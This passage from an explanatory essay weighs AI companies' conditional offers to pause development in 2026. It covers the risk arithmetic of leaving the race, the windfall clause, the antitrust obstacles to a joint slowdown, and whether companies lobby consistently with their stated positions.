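Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, notes that there were still no new laws by early December. By then, Amodei had proposed legal powers to block dangerous training runs and releases, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help develop the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

### What an offer to stop is worth

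A company that offers to stop if everyone else stops may have done all it should, but only if stopping alone would raise the risk or leave it unchanged. In the illustration where joining raises the risk to 11%, leaving would bring it back to 10%, so the company should leave even if its rivals don't. Where joining lowers the risk to 9.5%, the company can defend staying while it tries to arrange a joint halt, because that might remove nearly all of the remaining risk.

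A company also has many options between carrying on and leaving the race, such as delaying a release, holding back a dangerous ability or spending more on safety. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but the rivals in his analysis respond to a large slowdown by partly slowing down themselves. A company's duty to take such steps doesn't depend on a promise from anyone else, and the pauses of 2026 show that companies can take some of them.

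A conditional offer is useful only if others can tell when they have met the condition. Anthropic's condition in June, that no competitor should take advantage of the pause, was so broad that one small company anywhere could have kept it from being met. A serious offer would name the companies that have to take part, the kind of training they would stop, who would inspect them, and when the offer expires. It should also say what the company would do if only some of them agreed. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs failed partly because DuPont decided for itself whether its condition had been met.

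Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe a contract that binds no company until all its competitors have signed, so none needs to fear being the only one. Their version requires the winner of the race to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes, so that losing matters less. If the winner gave away half, and every company valued those gifts as highly as its own profits, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. In the earlier table, this lowers the risk for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability from 50% to zero. Real companies would value the gifts less, and Bova and colleagues concede that a company powerful enough to win might break its word.

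Competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown, because competitors who agree to produce less can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. But American law generally allows competitors to ask Congress together for a rule that binds them all, so competition law can't excuse a company for failing to support one.

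That makes lobbying a good test of a conditional offer. A company that says it can't slow down alone is asking for a rule that applies to everyone, so it would contradict itself by lobbying against such a rule. It needn't support every bill, since some are badly written and some would mainly burden small competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Anthropic of proposing fixed costs that only large companies could absorb. A company that opposes a bill can answer that kind of suspicion by publishing the changes that would win its support, and supporting the bill if legislators make them.

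Anthropic's record on this is mixed. A draft bill it was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's main lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei's November proposal would let states keep stricter rules. It is also more specific than OpenAI's, which doesn't explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

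Honest advocacy also means telling legislators, investors and the public the same thing about the danger. A company that argues the world is safer with it in the race should let outsiders check its estimates of the risk with and without it. It should also say in advance what evidence would make it leave. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but a company could believe that safe AI is possible and still be making the race more dangerous.
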